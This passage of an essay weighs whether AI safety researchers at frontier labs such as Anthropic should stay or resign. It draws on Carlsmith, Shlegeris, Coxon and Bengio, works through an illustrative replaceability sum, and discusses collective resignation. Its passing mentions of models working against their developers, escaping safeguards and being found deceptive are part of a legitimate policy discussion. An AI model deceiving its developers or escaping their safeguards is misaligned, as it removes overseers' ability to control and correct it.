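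Coxon told Time, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that a kind of fatalism kept his colleagues working. They accepted that the race was happening and thought they could at best make their own work as safe as possible, even if there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. In his posts, Coxon asks lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". His advice is less demanding than Bengio's, because researchers can call attention to the danger without resigning, as Hubinger did.

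His evidence is also mostly about the future. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. That forecast is a reasonable basis for deciding where to spend the next few years, but it is not evidence that managers were already overruling the safety staff.

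### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith answered many of these arguments before Bengio made them. He spent almost seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) shares the critics' fears, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway.

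He joined because he thinks the good Anthropic can do at the frontier outweighs its contribution to the race. It can study the most capable models and share the results, show the public their frightening behaviour, set an example for other companies and argue for sensible laws. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. His wariness was prudent, because about three months after he joined, the company withdrew its promise to pause.

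Carlsmith adds that a lab that does more harm than good can still be the right place for a particular person. Employees normally strengthen whatever their institution is doing, so joining a harmful one is normally harmful, but someone whose own work counteracts the harm may be an exception. One reader thought the essay made a full case against working at Anthropic but reached the opposite conclusion, and said Carlsmith had ignored a better option, campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith's answer is that many proposals for a pause are meant to give safety research more time, so somebody has to do the research. That is a good reason for some people to work at labs, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith, already a well-known writer on the subject, should be one of them, and he says he isn't sure he should.

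Access is the most concrete advantage of staying, and Bengio concedes it. Lab employees can study a model before anyone outside sees it, and they may hear about accidents that the company has not announced. METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack only because the company let them. But outsiders' access is improving in places. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until the summer of 2026, reports in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic has brought in external evaluators to work inside the company. If other labs do the same, a researcher at METR could see much of what an employee sees without adding to the lab's reputation. However, a lab can end the evaluators' access unless a law or contract forbids it.

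In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood argues that a few careful people can do a lot of good even at a careless company. Shlegeris imagines a lab that is rushing, whose leaders say they care about AI risk but do little about it, and where ten employees take seriously the danger that a model will work against its developers. These employees have little political influence, so whatever they do must use few resources and be easy for everyone else to comply with. The company must find it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. They could still gather evidence of danger, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research. People outside could help by designing safeguards that such a small team can run.

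Other researchers doubted that the ten could achieve so much. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the lab's computing power. At a company with 1,000 researchers, they would be 1% of the research staff, and one commenter guessed that they would get only about 0.3% of the computing power, because a lab gives more chips to work it values. The commenter also thought that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's job harder, though the ten might manage to review records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. Others feared that the company would keep the ten away from its riskiest projects, or would stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it had decided they cause trouble.

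These objections greatly reduce the likely benefit but don't eliminate it. A small team can use little computing power to find out that a model is deceptive, but it can't make managers shelve the model the way OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Shlegeris, advises most people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. It makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. Carlsmith, however, felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt joining some of its competitors, because he thinks better of its attitude to safety. He acknowledges that so many safety researchers work there that they may start to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company and leave other organisations short of talent, and that he is adding to the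 problem.

### Working out the sum

One can combine these arguments in a single sum for a researcher deciding whether to stay:

net effect of staying = (restraint she adds − restraint a replacement would add) − (progress she speeds up − progress a replacement would speed up) − legitimacy she lends

Restraint is everything the researcher does that makes a catastrophe less likely, from discovering a flaw to delaying a launch. Legitimacy is the harm from the undeserved trust her reputation brings the lab, beyond what a replacement's reputation would bring. All the terms are measured in points, and one point is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of catastrophe. The numbers that follow are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

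Suppose a safety researcher adds 10 points of restraint and her replacement would add 4. Her work also makes models a little more useful, and the faster progress costs 3 points, where the replacement's work would cost 2. Her good name costs another 2:

(10 − 4) − (3 − 2) − 2 = 3

The researcher should stay at the lab if she could do less than 3 points of good elsewhere. If her best outside job is worth 2 points, staying is slightly better. The table shows the results when a few of the assumptions change.

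| Case | Restraint beyond a replacement | Progress beyond a replacement | Legitimacy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, less careful replacement | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | +3 |
| Same researcher, equally careful replacement | 10 − 10 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Same researcher, lab leaves the post empty | 10 − 0 = 10 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 | +5 |
| Famous safety researcher, less careful replacement | 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 | −3 |
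| Pretraining researcher, similar replacement | 1 − 1 = 0 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Pretraining researcher, lab leaves the post empty | 1 − 0 = 1 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 1 | −20 |

The answer depends heavily on who would replace the safety researcher. With an outside job worth 2 points, she should leave if her replacement would add more than 5 points of restraint, half of what she adds herself. The claim that "somebody worse would take my job" is therefore plausible at a lab that careful people avoid, but doubtful at Anthropic, where many of them want to work.

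The legitimacy a researcher gives a lab can also reverse the result. The first case assumes this does 2 points of harm, but if it does more than 3, the researcher should leave. A famous scientist may improve a lab's image far more than an unknown one without restraining the lab any more, so the case against taking such a job is strongest for people like Bengio. Legitimacy is also the term with the least evidence, because nobody has measured how much trust the labs gain from their safety staff.

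In both cases, somebody in Coxon's position does more harm than good by working at the lab, but how much more varies widely. If Anthropic soon hired an equally good pretraining researcher, his leaving barely slowed the race, and most of the resignation's value came from what he said when he left.

Replaceability reduces both the blame for speeding up AI and the credit for making it safer. If a pretraining researcher speeds up progress by 20 points, but the lab would have had 18 of them anyway, he is responsible for only 2. Likewise, a safety researcher who contributes 10 points gets credit for only 6 if the other 4 would have happened without her. It could be true that AI would advance without a given researcher but nobody else would do her safety work, if many people can improve models and few can find their dangers. Anyone who relies on this argument should have some evidence that nobody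 else would do the safety work, such as a post that stayed vacant for months.

The calculation also leaves out where the replacement comes from. If a researcher moves from Anthropic to METR and Anthropic hires someone from METR to replace her, the two have swapped jobs and little else has changed.

Some people will object to deciding by consequences alone. Carlsmith separates whether a job has good consequences from whether it is permissible to take it, though he thinks taking a lab job is right for at least some of the safety researchers he knows. Someone who thinks it is wrong to help impose a risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it won't think it is excusable just because someone else would have done the job.

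### One resignation or many

The lab can usually replace one researcher, but if many leave at once, it runs out of good candidates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 50 safety researchers who each add 10 points of restraint. Ten good candidates outside would add 8 points each, and anyone else the lab could hire would add 2. If one researcher leaves, the lab loses 10 − 8 = 2 points. If all 50 leave, it loses 500 points and gets back only (10 × 8) + (40 × 2) = 160. That is a loss of 340 points, or 6.8 for each person who left, more than three times the loss from a single departure.

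The possible benefit grows too, because a company can explain away one resignation, but lawmakers would find it hard to ignore the loss of a whole safety department. When safety researchers debated this in an online forum, one argued that a joint resignation in protest at the race would alarm policymakers. A lab researcher replied that the company could present other employees as its alignment staff, since many engineers already work on getting models to do what users want and most of them wouldn't quit. OpenAI's record gives this reply some support, since much of its safety staff left in 2024 and the company kept releasing models.

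A mass departure of pretraining researchers would hurt a lab more directly. On the table's scale, a researcher who leaves alone slows progress by 2 points, but if many left together and the lab could replace none of them, each departure could slow it by as much as 20.

The fatalism that Coxon describes has a weakness. Each of his colleagues could correctly conclude that the race would continue if they alone quit, but it couldn't continue if they all did. Carlsmith treats the same problem between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the participants should coordinate to avoid a race. He doesn't think this obliges Anthropic to stop alone, because some competitors would keep racing whatever anyone else did. That argument is weaker for employees, since a lab would slow down if enough of its researchers left, even if others stayed regardless.

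Still, researchers don't want to be the first to resign. They could each pledge to resign only if several hundred colleagues made the same pledge, so they would learn how many agreed before anyone gave up a job. The July letter on pacing AI development shows that lab employees can organise, but asking the government for help was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been.

Researchers who leave and researchers who stay can also reinforce each other. Coxon was free to attack the company because he had left it, and his warning carried more weight once Hubinger, who had stayed, confirmed it.

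### Do pay and belonging distort insiders' judgement?

Many of the people making this choice have a lot of money at stake. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. An employee who owns shares could lose a fortune if her lab decided to slow down.

There is little sign that lab pay makes insiders underrate the danger. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and Alexander argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with them. He cites a 2024 survey, mostly of academics, in which 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. If pay were distorting insiders' beliefs, lab employees would probably be noticeably calmer than professors.

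Pay and friendship could more easily distort the belief that working at the lab is the right response to the danger. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone can keep her job and shares with a clear conscience as long as she thinks the other labs are worse. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's view that many lab leaders share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic think they can do good with AI only if they stay among the leading companies.

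Zarkesh describes how that belief can sustain itself. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and China, because a more charitable view would make their own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that a source of pride might have made the world worse, and recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Coxon had similarly told Axios of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

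Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each change suited the business, as one would expect from motivated reasoning. But honest people might have made the same changes if their rivals really were reckless and catching up. Zarkesh also credits the company with decisions that went against its business interests, such as delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

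Former employees' accounts have their own bias. Someone who leaves and later decides that the lab was right is unlikely to publish an open letter about it. People who leave also start talking to new people, who have assumptions of their own. Zarkesh talked with employees of other labs, AI safety people and journalists. Even so, Coxon and Zarkesh describe much the same habit of mind, and both consider the company's concern for safety sincere. That makes them more believable than critics who attribute everything to greed. Coxon also gave up his equity to leave, so a stake in Anthropic's share price did not shape what he said.

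Carlsmith tried to protect his judgement before he started at Anthropic. He had already published his main views on AI, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there, and said that if the job kept him from writing as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see Anthropic's shares fall. One reader reasonably asked why he was comfortable taking equity, since he might have to judge a model unsafe and lose a large sum by saying so. An employee who turns down equity, or commits to giving it away, removes much of the financial pressure, but not the social pressure of working every day with people who believe in the company.

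Bengio's story shows that motivated reasoning doesn't require shares in a lab. By his own account, attachment to his life's work misled him, and his life's work is now preventing an AI catastrophe. LawZero's early donors included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which share that aim. His letter is also a recruitment notice. He would find it awkward to conclude that safety researchers do more good at Anthropic than at LawZero.

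Other outsiders have interests too. Redwood develops safeguards that lab staff have to install, so Shlegeris has a professional reason to want careful people there. Benton has joined an evaluator whose work matters more if the public distrusts the labs' own tests. Johnston reports that online critics go much further, accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He distrusts the critics' own backers but agrees that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings and deserve scepticism.

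There is still more reason to suspect that money biases lab employees. Many researchers at METR or LawZero could probably earn more at a lab if they changed their minds, so money gives them little reason to keep their present opinions. Social pressure affects the two groups more evenly. Someone whose friends and funders all fear extinction would also risk those relationships by deciding that the labs are careful enough. A researcher with a job offer can avoid some of these biases by asking people on both sides for facts instead of advice, such as which decisions the last person in the role changed and who else applied for it.
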